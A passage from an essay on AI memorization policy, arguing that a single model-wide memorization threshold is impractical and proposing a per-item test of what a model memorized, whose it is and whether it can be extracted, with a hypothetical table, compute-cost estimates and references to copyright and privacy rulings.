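A threshold would also be hard to define. Persuasiveness and hacking skill can be graded at least roughly for a whole model, but a single grade for memorization would have to combine recall of *1984*, *Sandman Slim*, the periodic table and millions of people's personal details. A low limit would penalize useful recall, and a high one could allow a model to recite entire books.

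Thresholds for other capabilities already cover the most dangerous case, a model that has memorized instructions for making a pathogen. A test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons should detect the danger regardless of whether the model remembers the method or works it out, so a separate threshold for memorization would add little.

The omission is therefore reasonable for frameworks about catastrophic risk, provided other rules deal with the smaller harms. Copyright and privacy law do this, but mostly after a company has trained its model, when removing particular data is harder than leaving it out would have been.

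### Testing each item

A context-dependent test would ask what the model memorized, whose it is and whether it comes out. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What the model memorized | Whose it is | Does it come out? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The periodic table | Nobody's | Yes | None, since recall is the benefit |
| *Frankenstein* | Nobody's, as the copyright has expired | Yes | None |
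| A recent novel, in a hosted model | The author's | Only after a jailbreak | Stronger safeguards, or a license |
| The same novel, in open weights | The author's | Yes, and users can remove any safeguard | A license, or removal before release |
| A private person's address | That person's | In one of 200 attempts | Removal from the training data, and a filter until then |

This test is better than a threshold for the whole model because it permits harmless recall and matches each response to a particular harm. It also fits the legal questions, because the Munich court considered particular lyrics and the EDPB's test depends on how likely personal data is to be obtained from the model.

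Computing time is one obstacle. Cooper and colleagues' experiments took 394 days on a single graphics processor (GPU), or about 0.13 days for each book and model. At that rate, checking one model against all 200,000 books in Books3 would take about 26,000 GPU-days, or less than a month on 1,000 GPUs, which a large developer could manage. Personal data is harder to check, because the developer would first have to find it among trillions of tokens, and compiling a list of it might create a new privacy risk.

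Whether a memorized item can be extracted can also change, since a new jailbreak might produce text that a hosted model had not previously output. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test after release. For open weights, it should assume that determined users will extract whatever the model has memorized.

The three questions also leave out benefit. The periodic table passes because it belongs to nobody, not because it is useful. A rare medical case would fail if the patient could be identified, even if it improved many diagnoses. A developer could add a fourth question about what the model would lose if it kept the facts but not the wording, or if the item were removed altogether. The loss is probably small for a recited novel but might be large for the medical case. If it is large, the developer would have to consider whether removing the identifying details would protect the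 patient and still leave the model able to recognize the disease.
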